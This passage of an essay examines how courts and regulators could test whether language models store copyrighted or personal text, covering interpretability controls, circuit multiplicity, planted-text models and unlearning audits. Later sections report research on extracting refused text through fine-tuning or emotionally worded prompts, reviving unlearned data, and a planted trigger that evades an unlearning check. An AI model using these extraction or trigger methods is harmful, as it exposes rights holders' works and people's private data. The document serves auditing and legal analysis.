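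To run the test, an expert needs the true training order, or a random sample of it, and evidence that the developer shuffled the data. The expert must also be able to query the suspect model, preferably for token probabilities, though the researchers could estimate these from ordinary text output. A developer may not want to reveal its training data, so Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest using only a part that it is willing to disclose, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. Another version of the test works with only text from the suspect model, but it requires either several hundred thousand tokens of that text or retraining several models on reshuffled data.

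### Judging a developer's training decisions

Randomness in the training data can also reveal the effect of a developer's choices. The New York Times alleges that OpenAI gave the newspaper's articles extra weight in training. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses Pythia to show how one might test whether such a decision increased memorization.

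The makers of the Pile repeated the sources they considered best, up to three times in the case of Wikipedia. They had also set aside some documents from each source at random for testing, and Pythia never trained on these. Chance alone decided which Wikipedia articles went into the training data and which stayed out, as in a drug trial. Any systematic difference in how well Pythia predicts the two groups must come from the training. Wei's team estimated it with a simple regression:

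$$Y_i = \alpha + \beta D_i + \epsilon_i$$

$Y_i$ measures how strongly Pythia memorized document $i$, and $D_i$ is 1 if the document was in the training data and 0 if it wasn't. The coefficient $\beta$ is the average effect of including a document at its chosen weight. This is close to counterfactual memorization, but it needs no retraining because it compares many documents in one model instead of one document in many models.

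The researchers measured up to 1,000 documents from each group in each of the Pile's 22 sources. In the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, the differences were small compared with the ordinary variation between sources. They conclude that repeating a document a few times did little to make Pythia memorize it, and that a claimant who proves a document was given extra weight has not proved that the model memorized it.

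However, the averages could hide a handful of documents that Pythia memorized very well, and a copyright case may depend on those documents. The result also applies only to Pythia, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. Their advice to developers is more widely useful. If a company holds back a random share of each source before training, it can later measure the effects of its decisions, and an expert can check the answer. A newspaper publisher could ask for the same analysis of its own articles if the developer had held some back.

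They also tried to predict what would happen if a developer had left out an entire source. They had no random assignment to use for this, so they counted how many similar snippets each source had elsewhere in the Pile and related the count to Pythia's error. They predicted that removing most sources would change little, with court opinions and biomedical papers among the exceptions. These predictions are too weak to support a developer's claim that Books3 made no difference, because the regression has only 22 data points, nobody retrained Pythia to check the predictions, and the count of similar snippets predicted verbatim memorization poorly.

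Wei's team proposes that US courts build this kind of analysis into fair use. Under their "fair learning" standard, a developer would have to show that its training decisions did not substantially increase memorization of copyrighted text. The burden would fall first on the developer because it has the data and expertise, and the claimant could then point out gaps in the analysis. Courts would decide how much memorization is too much. They would also need a baseline, since training on a novel at all can only increase memorization compared with leaving it out. The standard makes more sense for choices such as repeating a source five times instead of once, where a developer could have trained a useful model either way.

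## Testing whether an interpretability finding is reliable

An expert who measures extraction can count false alarms on texts the model never saw, and an expert who uses influence scores on a small model can check them by retraining it. Few mechanistic studies include a comparable check. Before relying on a circuit or a feature, a court would want to know whether the method reports findings even when there is nothing to find, and whether a second competent analyst would find the same thing. These questions are close to two *Daubert* factors, a technique's error rate and the standards controlling its use. Researchers have begun to test interpretability methods on both questions, and the results are mostly discouraging.

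### A dead salmon and an untrained network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many spots separately without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research keeps producing results like this. Its equivalent of the salmon is a network with the same architecture as a trained model but random weights. This network has learned nothing, so if a method finds an explanation in it, that explanation is a false positive.

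One of the paper's experiments used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. The researchers trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using 1,000 sentences from reviews and activations from BERT, an older language model. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer. The researchers then repeated the experiment on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and the trained model's results were not statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies at any layer.

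A probe can classify reviews accurately from a random network's activations because the network still turns different words into different activations. The probe can learn that the activations produced by "dreadful" go with bad reviews, but then the probe, rather than the network, has learned about reviews. Its accuracy shows only that someone could recover the words from the activations.

Another experiment tested whether a small Pythia model contains a map of the world. A probe explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude from the token embeddings of place names, before any layer had processed them. It still explained about 38% after the names had passed through layers with random weights. The trained layers outperformed the random ones, but by much less than they outperformed guessing.

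The proposed remedy is the same significance test as in the matched comparison for extraction, with randomized models as the controls. The analyst applies the interpretability method to the real model and the randomized models, then counts how many randomized models score at least as high as the real one. With 20 randomized models, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The test doesn't require training a new model, so it is practical even for large models.

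Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a prediction, failed a similar check in 2018. Julius Adebayo and co-authors randomized the weights of trained networks and found that the maps could still look plausible. Viewers expect the map of a bird photograph to outline the bird, and a method that only picks out edges will do that whatever the network has learned. A map that highlights "Privet Drive" could mislead a jury in the same way, because those words look important to anyone who knows the book.

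Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features, have the problem too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied them to Pythia models of many sizes and to randomized versions of the same models. Software can score a feature by writing a description of it and checking how well the description predicts when the feature is active. In many settings, features from random models scored about as well as those from trained ones, probably because a feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe, and even an untrained network responds differently to different words. The finding concerns average scores, so particular features in a trained model may still be meaningful, but a high score doesn't establish that.

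A random network is too weak a control for a dispute about memorization. It can't write English, so a supposed marker of recitation could be absent from it even if the marker responds to any fluent or predictable prose in the trained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls this kind of correction a low bar and suggests other controls, such as partly trained versions of the model. The best control would be a model that is equally good at English but wasn't trained on the disputed text, like the control models that Huang and colleagues trained.

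### Eighty-five circuits for one small network

After the dead salmon study, neuroscience had a second reliability problem when different research groups analyzed the same brain scans and reached different results. An interpretability method can likewise pass every test against random networks and still lead different researchers to different results on the same model.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual criteria for a good mechanistic explanation allow only one. They settled the question for networks so small that a computer could try every possibility. One network computed XOR, a logical function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. The researchers:

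1. listed every possible circuit in the network
2. ran each circuit alone, with everything else removed
3. kept those that got every answer right
4. looked for all the ways to read the neurons in those circuits as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fit their activations

The study found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations of a network with nine neurons and inputs in total. It also started from two possible algorithms for XOR and looked for places where the network might carry them out. This search found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

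As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Preferring simpler circuits still left more than one. Training a network on several functions at once lowered the count, up to about four functions. This is mildly encouraging for language models because they learn many tasks. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

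These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that language models could behave differently, but they say that anyone who believes the problem goes away at larger scale should show why. That seems fair when the explanation will be used as evidence.

A still smaller example, from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, shows how the problem arises. An input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two components each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1:

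$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \text{ or } B$$

A circuit containing only $A$ always gives the right output, and so does one containing only $B$. They are equally simple, so simplicity is no reason to prefer either, but experiments can rule out both. If the analyst forces $A$ to be 1 while $X$ is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only $B$ outputs 0. Forcing $B$ to be 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only $A$, which leaves the circuit containing both. In a large model, however, nobody knows in advance which experiments will distinguish the possible circuits.

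Suppose two groups of components in a language model can each supply the word "proud" in the first sentence of *Harry Potter*. An expert who switches off one group will see no change and may wrongly conclude that the group isn't involved. Two experts could each find a different group and contradict each other in court, even though both findings were real.

Finding different circuits for the same behavior is a serious problem for claims about where a model stores a text, but much less of a problem for the claim that the model stores it. Finding 85 circuits for XOR in a network gives no reason to doubt that the network computes XOR. Similarly, if a developer shows that two experts found different circuits for a song lyric, that does not undermine evidence that the lyric was extracted from the model.

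### Faithfulness scores

The faithfulness scores that researchers use to support a circuit depend on how they disable everything outside it. They can set the other activations to zero, set them to an average, or replace them with activations from a different prompt. Each method disrupts the model differently, and the recitation circuits of Lasy and colleagues scored well only when the activations came from a different prompt.

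Joseph Miller and co-authors compared such choices in 2024. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) summarizes their results as showing that seemingly insignificant changes greatly altered the scores, so a score depends on the researcher's decisions as well as the circuit.

Analysts should also report both sufficiency, which is how well the circuit works alone, and comprehensiveness, which is how much worse the model does without it. In the two-copy example, the circuit containing only $A$ has perfect sufficiency, but its comprehensiveness is zero because $B$ takes over when $A$ is removed.

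### 15,840 analyses of one behavior

Mahale's own study measured how far such choices affect a conclusion that someone might file with a regulator. The filing in question is the technical documentation required by Annex IV of the EU AI Act. The model was GPT-2 small, with 12 layers, and the task was to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Ben left, Ben gave the keys to" with the right name. Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance and took every setting from published software. Seven choices were allowed to vary:

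| Choice left to the analyst | Share of pairs that conflict if everyone makes the same choice |
|---|---|
| How to score a circuit | 59.4% |
| What to put in place of a disabled signal | 70.1% |
| Which discovery method to use | 70.2% |
| Where to set the cutoff that fixes the circuit's size | 70.7% |
| How to alter the comparison prompts | 70.9% |
| Which wording of the prompts to use | 72.3% |
| Which prompts to sample | 73.1% |

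The plan had 18,480 combinations. One of the seven discovery methods crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the cutoff. For each of the remaining 7,561, a fixed program turned the circuit into a statement about which layers were mainly responsible and how widely the circuit spread through the model. Nine different statements came out:

| Layers named | Spread | Analyses | Share |
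|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Distributed | 3,107 | 41.1% |
| Late | Sparse | 2,153 | 28.5% |
| Late | Moderate | 657 | 8.7% |
| Late | Distributed | 489 | 6.5% |
| Early | Sparse | 477 | 6.3% |
| Middle | Moderate | 283 | 3.7% |
| Middle | Sparse | 269 | 3.6% |
| Middle | Distributed | 90 | 1.2% |
| Early | Moderate | 36 | 0.5% |

The flip rate is the chance that two analyses picked at random lead to different statements. With $n_c$ analyses behind statement $c$ and $N$ in total, anyone can recompute it from the table:

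$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)} = 1 - \frac{15{,}341{,}442}{57{,}161{,}160} \approx 0.732$$

Pairs conflict 73.2% of the time. The two most common statements contradict each other, since one attributes the behavior to the early layers and the other to the late ones. Even if all analysts agree on how to score a circuit, the most influential choice, 59.4% of pairs still conflict.

The headline rate combines circuits of very different sizes. About a third had 10 connections, and more than a quarter had 10,000. All the circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement, which was almost certainly "early, distributed", judging from the counts. Much of the conflict is therefore between analysts who kept few connections and analysts who kept thousands.

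Among circuits of equal size, the flip rate falls to 27%, compared with 42% for random circuits of the same sizes, so the discovery methods do pick up something about the model. But the 27% includes the very large circuits, which never disagreed. Without those circuits, the rates recomputed from Mahale's figures for each size are about 45% for discovered circuits and 70% for random ones. Two analysts who agreed to look for a circuit of 50 or 100 connections would still disagree about half the time.

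Differences in size also affect the finding that the median pair of circuits shares only 4% of its connections. By this measure, a circuit of 10 connections that lies wholly inside one of 10,000 has an overlap of 0.1%. Other researchers had found that circuits with different parts can carry out the same computation, so the conflicts might be superficial. But the circuits also behaved differently, which is harder to dismiss. When Mahale ran each circuit alone and checked which test sentences it got right, pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of the sentences, hardly more than expected by chance given how often each was right.

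These results come from one small model and one task unrelated to memorization, so circuits for reciting a lyric could be more or less stable. A repeat on a Pythia model was planned but had not been run when the paper appeared in August 2026. The study also counts every combination of settings equally, although experts would choose some far more often than others. More than half of the analyses that produced a statement used comprehensiveness to score the circuit, because the other measures usually yielded no circuit that met the cutoff.

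### A test for filing a claim

Mahale proposes that nobody should file a claim based on a circuit without showing how much of the analysis supports it. The analyst lists every setting that a competent person could defend, with a citation for each, and publishes the program that turns circuits into statements. The analyst then runs all the combinations and finds $\pi^*$, the share that lead to the most common statement. The claim passes at tolerance $\alpha$ if

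$$\pi^* \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20% require agreement of at least 95%, 90% and 80%. The GPT-2 result reached 41.1% and failed all three. Mahale also tried vaguer statements. One of these, meant for a person affected by an automated decision, had only two possible versions, and the more common version reached 72.9%, still below all three thresholds.

This test is useful in court partly because the judge doesn't have to decide which expert chose the right settings. An expert who claims that a model recites a song mainly from its upper layers could report the share of defensible analyses that support the claim, which might be 90% or only 40%.

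A claim can pass this test and still be wrong, because the test measures only whether analysts agree. In Mahale's own data, random circuits with 1,000 or more connections always led to the same statement, because circuits that large touch every part of the model. They would pass with a perfect score. The test therefore needs a random baseline, so that a claim counts only if analysts agree on it and would not have agreed on it with random circuits. The party making the claim also draws up the list of settings, so the other side should be able to add to it.

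### Would standard protocols help?

Several researchers have called for common standards. Mahale describes a case in which two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same behavior, and a third found both partly right but impossible to compare. Those who reported the case want guidelines for auditing such findings, and others have built a shared benchmark for comparing methods.

If a protocol fixed all seven of Mahale's choices, analysts would agree almost automatically, but someone would still have to show that the protocol gives correct answers. The memorized passages an analysis starts from can also be unstable. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce some of theirs. They traced the failures to a small fraction of the tokens and questioned whether a strict exact match is a sound definition of memorization.

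Another approach is to keep only what every analysis finds. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) maps how a model reaches an answer, trims the map at several thresholds, and keeps only the connections that remain every time. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the resulting circuits were about one-fortieth the size of all the trimmed maps combined, yet they carried 81% and 89% of the total measured influence. In 20 experiments that copied activations from one prompt to another, the components in these circuits moved the model's answer 57% as far as all the candidate components did, compared with 20% for the same number of random components.

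This precaution is sensible and adds little computing time, but it varies only the thresholds. In Mahale's study, agreeing on the cutoff lowered the 73% flip rate by just 2.5 percentage points. The thresholds in the two studies are not quite equivalent, but a circuit that survives every threshold could still disappear under a different scoring rule. Parekh also used short factual prompts, not recitation.

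### Judging an explanation by its use or its predictions

Some researchers reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it is useful. If altering certain components reliably stops a model from reciting a song, an engineer who wants to prevent recitation may not care that altering other components would have worked too. Méloux and colleagues consider this position legitimate, provided the researcher says what the explanation is for.

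Judging a finding by its usefulness suits engineers better than courts. An expert can testify that an alteration stops the model from reciting the song, since anyone can repeat the experiment. Uniqueness matters when the expert goes on to conclude that the song is stored in these components. Usefulness still needs a control, as the *Dead Salmons* paper points out, because an alteration might stop the recitation simply by damaging the model.

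*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter requirement, that claims about a model's internals be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict what the model will do in new conditions. Of the four families of methods it rates, none clearly meets all three standards. Sparse autoencoders get a "maybe" for falsifiability and prediction and a "no" for reproducibility, while probes pass on reproducibility. The BERT experiment shows that reproducibility isn't enough, because a probe may find the same thing every time in a network that has learned nothing.

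They illustrate the need for prediction with a translation model. Suppose that every doctor in its training data is a man, and that one neuron is active whenever the model chooses a masculine Spanish word for a doctor. The neuron might represent "doctor" or "male", and no test on similar sentences can show which. Testing a sentence about a man who is not a doctor can distinguish the two interpretations, because they lead to different predictions.

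A supposed memorization neuron would be similarly ambiguous. Passages that models memorize tend to be repeated, famous and easy to predict, and the neuron could be responding to any of these properties.

### Why famous text makes a poor test

Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, measured how hard it is to separate these properties. The training data for two families of open models, OLMo 2 and Pythia, is public, so software can count exactly how often a sentence appears in each collection. A test based on probability did little better than chance on ordinary sentences from the middle of six classic novels, and it did no better on sentences with hundreds of copies than on those with fewer than ten. It worked well only on famous lines, which had a median of about 1,200 copies. But because famous lines are common in both collections, nobody can tell whether a model predicts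 them easily because of the copies or because of whatever made them famous.

Nik Khah also compared the same sentence across the two families, to see whether the family with more copies of it predicted it better. Within each novel there was a tiny effect in that direction, with a rank correlation of about −0.08 between the difference in copies and the difference in prediction error.

The study also found a problem with a common control, in which researchers make an "unseen" sentence by changing one word of a real one. Models preferred the original in more than 90% of such pairs, but equally strongly whether the original had appeared once or a hundred times. The preference apparently arose because the original word was more natural than the substitute, not because the models had memorized the sentence.

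### Planting text in the Hubble models

Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding at random which texts a model sees, and how often. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hubble*, with a set of open models built for studying memorization. The main models have one or eight billion weights and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Each standard model, trained on ordinary web text, has a partner trained on the same text with extra material planted in it, including passages from old books, invented biographies and exam questions.

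The researchers first deleted web documents that matched the planted material. They then randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer levels for some of the smaller collections, and inserted the copies between ordinary documents. Because the assignment was random, texts with 256 copies are on average no more famous or predictable than texts with none.

So far the models have mainly served to test methods that look at outputs. These are the results of a simple membership test on the larger model trained on 500 billion tokens, where an AUC of 0.5 is again a coin toss:

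| Copies planted | AUC for passages from little-known books | AUC for biographies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The test is nearly useless for a text that appeared once and nearly perfect for one that appeared 64 times. Nik Khah found flat results up to 1,000 copies, but tested single sentences of 10 to 16 words, which carry much less evidence than a passage. OLMo 2 also trained on far more text, and Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies leaves a weaker trace when the training collection is larger.

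Memorization also depends on when a text appears in training. When the researchers planted texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model no longer showed signs of having memorized them. Planting them only in the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading them throughout. A developer's record that a book was in the training data is therefore weak evidence that the model stored the book, unless the record also shows how often and when the book appeared.

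The result also depended on the measure. The probability one model assigned to planted Wikipedia passages had risen by a statistically significant amount at four copies, but a test of exact reproduction showed no effect until there were 16. *Position* (2026), an argument for studying how models change during training, cites Hubble to support the view that verbatim memorization takes substantial repetition. That seems right for exact reproduction, but planting exam questions just once improved the model's answers on some tests.

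### Error rates for mechanistic methods

No one seems to have published a test of mechanistic methods on the Hubble models as of early December 2026, although their makers suggest studies of this kind. Such a test could supply the error rates that courts lack. Take a feature that supposedly becomes active when a model recites memorized text. A researcher could:

1. choose the feature and its threshold using one group of planted passages, then set that group aside
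2. run it on passages with zero copies, where every alarm is false
3. run it on all the passages in the standard model, which saw none of them, where again every alarm is false
4. run it on passages with 1 to 256 copies, and record how often it responds at each level
5. give the same models to other analysts without telling them which passages were planted, and count how often they agree

The standard model is a much better negative control than a random network. It writes fluent English and can predict a passage for all the ordinary reasons, but it has not trained on the planted copies.

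The number of unseen passages would matter, as it did for the forensic examiners with perfect scores. A method that raised no false alarms on 300 passages could still have a true error rate of 1%. Claiming a rate below 0.1% would require about 3,000 passages with no false alarms.

Misses are harder to count than false alarms because researchers know how often the model saw each passage, but not whether it memorized it. A method that doesn't detect a passage planted once may be right. Comparing the passage's probability in the two paired models would help, since a clear rise in the model trained on the passage must come from the planting. Researchers also don't know where the Hubble models store a passage. The location is known in the localization benchmark of Chang and colleagues, but only because the information is put there artificially, whereas the Hubble models learn passages through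 natural training. A claim about location would need some support from both.

An error rate measured on Hubble would also apply directly only to Hubble. Its largest model has eight billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3, and the planted texts are short passages rather than whole novels. An expert who applied the rate to a commercial chatbot would have to justify doing so, much as the experts in *Joiner* had to justify applying studies of mice to an electrician. A developer could avoid this problem by planting random passages in its own training data, at negligible cost, and letting both sides' experts test their methods on the model in dispute.

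## Showing that a text is not stored

To prove that its model does not contain a book, a developer needs to know how often the detection method misses text that is there. Researchers rarely measure this false-negative rate. A low false-positive rate protects the developer only from a wrong finding that the model contains the book. In a copyright case, the developer may only need to cast doubt on the claimant's evidence, but under Opinion 28/2024 a developer has to convince the data protection authority that its model is anonymous.

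The clearest proof that a model has not stored a text comes from its training data. Under Cooper and colleagues' definition of memorization, a model can't have memorized a text unless the text or a near-copy was in that data. A developer with complete records can search them for both, and if neither is there, the model doesn't need to be tested. But most disputes are about texts that the developer did train on.

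### What a failed extraction rules out

Suppose a developer prompts a model 3,000 times with the opening of a song, samples each answer independently, and never gets the lyrics. The 95% upper bound is the probability $p$ per try at which 3,000 misses in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

The result is therefore compatible with a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the lyrics on each try, which would yield about 1,000 copies in a million tries with that prompt. Lowering the upper bound on that chance to one in a million would take about three million tries, none of which produced the lyrics.

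The same arithmetic applies to a sample of people. If a model was trained on data about ten million people, and an auditor tests a random 3,000 of them and recovers nobody's data, up to 10,000 people (0.1%) could still be exposed.

With greedy decoding, 3,000 repeats count as one try. The bound also covers only one prompt, one decoding rule and one version of the model. Zhang and colleagues sampled the opening of *Harry Potter* 1,000 times from GPT-4o-mini, never got a similarity score above about 0.1, and described the model as genuinely safe. They then asked it for the first 100 words of *The Hobbit*. Answers to plain requests again scored around 0.1, but when they reworded the request as an emotional appeal, a cluster of answers scored around 0.7.

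A developer has the weights, so it can compute the probability of every passage in a book, rather than sampling, and score each against matched controls. Researchers did this for *Killer Instinct* and found a single window that stood out. Such a result is about the best negative result available for a book that a model was trained on. But Cooper and colleagues stress that a passage's failure to beat the controls is not evidence against memorization, because their test limits false alarms but how often it misses memorized passages is unknown.

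A developer could measure how often a test misses memorized passages by planting passages in the model's training data. If the test caught 90% of comparable memorized passages, a negative result would cut the odds that the model had memorized the disputed passage by a factor of about ten. The result would provide no evidence about kinds of memorization that the planted passages don't represent.

### Is the model too small to hold the book?

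Developers can also argue from size, since a model is far smaller than the text it was trained on. The best-known estimate of how much a model can hold comes from Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained small models on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. They knew exactly how many bits of information each collection of strings contained, and subtracted the number of bits needed to record the strings with the model's help. As they enlarged the collection, the amount memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. For a model with 70 billion weights, that gives

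$$70 \times 10^9 \times 3.6 = 252 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} \approx 31.5 \text{ gigabytes}$$

| | Approximate size in gigabytes |
|---|---|
| Estimated capacity of a model with 70 billion weights | 31.5 |
| Training text of 15 trillion tokens, at four characters each | 60,000 |
| One novel of 100,000 words | 0.0005 |

Morris and colleagues estimate the size of a 15-trillion-token corpus at only about 7,000 gigabytes, which is still more than 200 times the model's capacity, so the model can't have stored everything word for word. But it could hold about 59,000 uncompressed novels of this length, so its size is no reason to think that a particular novel is missing. The capacity averages about a sixtieth of a bit per training token, but training doesn't distribute it evenly. Llama 3.1 70B, a model of this size, reproduces a whole *Harry Potter* novel.

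Lemley and Cooper warn against treating 3.6 bits per weight as a general fact about language models, because the training conditions differed greatly from those of commercial models. The models behind the figure had at most 20 million weights, so applying it to a model with 70 billion means extrapolating by a factor of 3,500. Morris and colleagues call their measurements a lower bound, since training may not find the most efficient way to store the data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per weight in a different experiment with small models and random data.

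Neither conclusion depends on the exact number of bits per weight. At 0.8 bits per weight, the model could still hold about 13,000 novels. Even at 16 bits per weight, the whole file is 140 gigabytes, which is much too small for the training text.

Another result from the same study could give a developer better support. When Morris and colleagues trained models on enough real text, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones. But the researchers had carefully removed duplicates from their training data, and a famous book or song may appear many times in a commercial model's training data.

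The study also gives a reason to discount negative results from membership tests. It predicts that a simple test based on probability will do no better than guessing on an average text once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per weight. Llama 3.1 70B trained on more than 200 tokens per weight. A negative result on such a model is to be expected whether or not the text was in the training data.

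### Suppression and removal

Many developers have tried to stop their models from reproducing certain texts, and may offer the lack of such output as proof that the texts are not stored. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) distinguish removal, which eliminates a text's influence on the weights, from suppression, which makes the text less likely to appear in outputs. They point out that most methods of machine unlearning (attempts to make a trained model forget something) only suppress text when used on generative models.

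| Measure | What it changes | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Software around the model | Everything in the weights |
| Refusal training | Weights, so that the model declines certain requests | The text, for anyone who gets around the refusal |
| Unlearning by further training | Weights, so that the text becomes less probable | Possibly the text, in a form that ordinary prompts don't reveal |
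| Retraining from scratch without the text | All the weights | Whatever near-copies the developer failed to delete |

A filter is good evidence about what users see, which mattered in *Bartz*, but it is not evidence about the weights. It can also create another copy of the text. Cooper and colleagues note that a filter has to recognize Spiderman to block him, so the system as a whole may retain information that the developer has removed from the model. A filter for song lyrics would similarly need the lyrics or a fingerprint of them.

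Retraining a model without the data in question is the most reliable way to remove it, but even then the model may produce similar content. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained without copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, yet it can produce the character because he appears in people's personal photographs in its training data. A language model could also infer someone's illness from details in the prompt and what it has learned about similar people, even if that person was never in its training data. A data protection authority might reasonably worry about such an output, but it would not prove that the model had stored the person's medical file.

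### Bringing suppressed text back

Training a model further on other material can make it produce text that it had stopped producing. Cooper rejects the headline figure in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* but considers this well established. In work he co-wrote, training ChatGPT further through OpenAI's public service weakened its chatbot behavior, and the altered model then produced passages from New York Times articles longer than the fifty-token minimum. The articles came from ChatGPT's original training, so refusal had hidden them without removing them.

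Unlearned text can return in the same way. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers made a model unlearn a passage from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*. When they then trained it on general descriptions of the characters, the model reproduced the passage, although the descriptions didn't contain it.

Yoon and colleagues found that training on text with a similar sentence structure revived unlearned text more than training on text about the same subject, which researchers had assumed was the cause. They tested a model that had learned about 200 invented authors and then unlearned ten of them. Training it on questions that had the same sentence structure but were about different authors revived the ten names more than training it on other facts about the ten. In a test with Harry Potter trivia, even "Lorem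 ipsum" filler text revived the unlearned material about as well as text about Harry Potter. A company that customizes an unlearned model for a harmless purpose could therefore undo the unlearning by accident. Rewriting the material in many sentence structures before unlearning it made recovery much harder.

Prompting can fail to reveal material that a model still stores. In one experiment in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning reduced a model's score on the target material from 78.9 to 0. The score stayed at or near 0 under paraphrased prompts, attempts to bypass safeguards and worked examples, but further training restored it to 78.2.

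Recovery tests also need a control. A model can learn a text during the test, so a high score after unlimited retraining is very weak evidence that the text was still stored. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) compares the unlearned model with one that was never trained on the target material, and gives both the same amount of further training. If the unlearned model recovers the material consistently faster, it probably retained some trace of it.

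Some methods hold up much better. After using the method proposed in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) to make a model forget five topics, researchers retrained the model on two of them and asked it 60 questions about the other three. It answered 3 correctly after 200 training steps and 9 after 1,000. Developers who use such a method have a stronger case that a text is not stored than those who only train the model to refuse, but the test covered short factual answers, not pages of a novel.

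### What audits of unlearning have found

Benchmarks for unlearning mostly use greedy decoding, which produces only one response to each question. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) instead sampled many responses and scored the one that revealed the most. Leakage rose sharply with the number of samples for almost every method they tested.

One of their examples shows why such an audit also needs controls. A news article reported that bus route 669 would replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland. Three unlearned models gave irrelevant answers under greedy decoding, but each gave the number 669 in at least one of 64 samples. A model retrained without the articles did too, presumably by guessing a number close to 666, so the leak on this question isn't evidence that anything remained in the weights. Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose their own method, which leaked almost nothing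 about the invented authors in 128 samples per question.

Personal data can sometimes be recovered from a model after unlearning. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented birth years, blood types, insurance numbers and postcodes for 400 fictional people, then applied five unlearning methods to part of the data. These methods often reverse the training process to lower the probability of the correct answer. After one of them, the model answered questions about postcodes with nonsense, but the researchers recovered up to 97% of the postcodes it was meant to forget by picking the least probable letter or digit at each step.

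Unlearning had moved the correct characters from the top of the model's ranking to the bottom, where they were just as easy to find. The weights still encode the text, but this doesn't fit the usual definition of memorization because the text now has an unusually low probability. An authority that checked only for high probabilities would have passed the model. Recovering text this way should be much harder with a novel, since the next token could be almost any word and many wrong words are also very improbable.

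An audit can also miss a leak by testing for the wrong thing. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026), researchers planted a secret that a model would reveal when given a particular trigger. The model passed a check after unlearning, but the trigger still produced the secret every time. The documents that taught the model the trigger looked ordinary, so they were in the data that unlearning was supposed to preserve.

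Auditors should also test the version that the company runs. Companies often round a model's weights to fewer bits to save memory, and *DurableUn* (2026) warns that a regulator could approve a 16-bit model while the public uses a 4-bit version that leaks. The evidence that rounding causes leaks is mixed. Rounding did little to recover the postcodes in Hu's experiments. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a method that, after rounding to four bits, scored 5.79 out of 100 for verbatim memorization on news and 0.87 on books.

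### Can an internal test certify absence?

Since outputs can mislead, several researchers want auditors to examine the model's activations. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) trained probes on unlearned Llama models and found that the probes could still distinguish the supposedly forgotten texts from others. They also estimated "residual knowledge", the information shared by the original and unlearned models about which texts were to be forgotten, and suggest that a value near zero might certify unlearning. However, their estimate is a lower bound, so although a high value is a warning, a value near zero doesn't rule out information that the probes missed.

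A high value also needs checking, because probes can succeed even on networks with random weights. *Open-MMUnlearning* requires a probe to beat a control on people or things that were not in the probe's training data.

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) gives the clearest reason not to treat a missing internal marker as proof that a text is not stored. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish memorized texts, such as a software license, from paraphrases in the same style that the model hadn't memorized. The probe also worked on memorized texts it had not seen before, and it kept working after other methods had stopped the model from reciting them. But when the researchers deleted the signal the probe detected, the model kept reciting. A developer could therefore present a model that lacks the marker but still prints the text.

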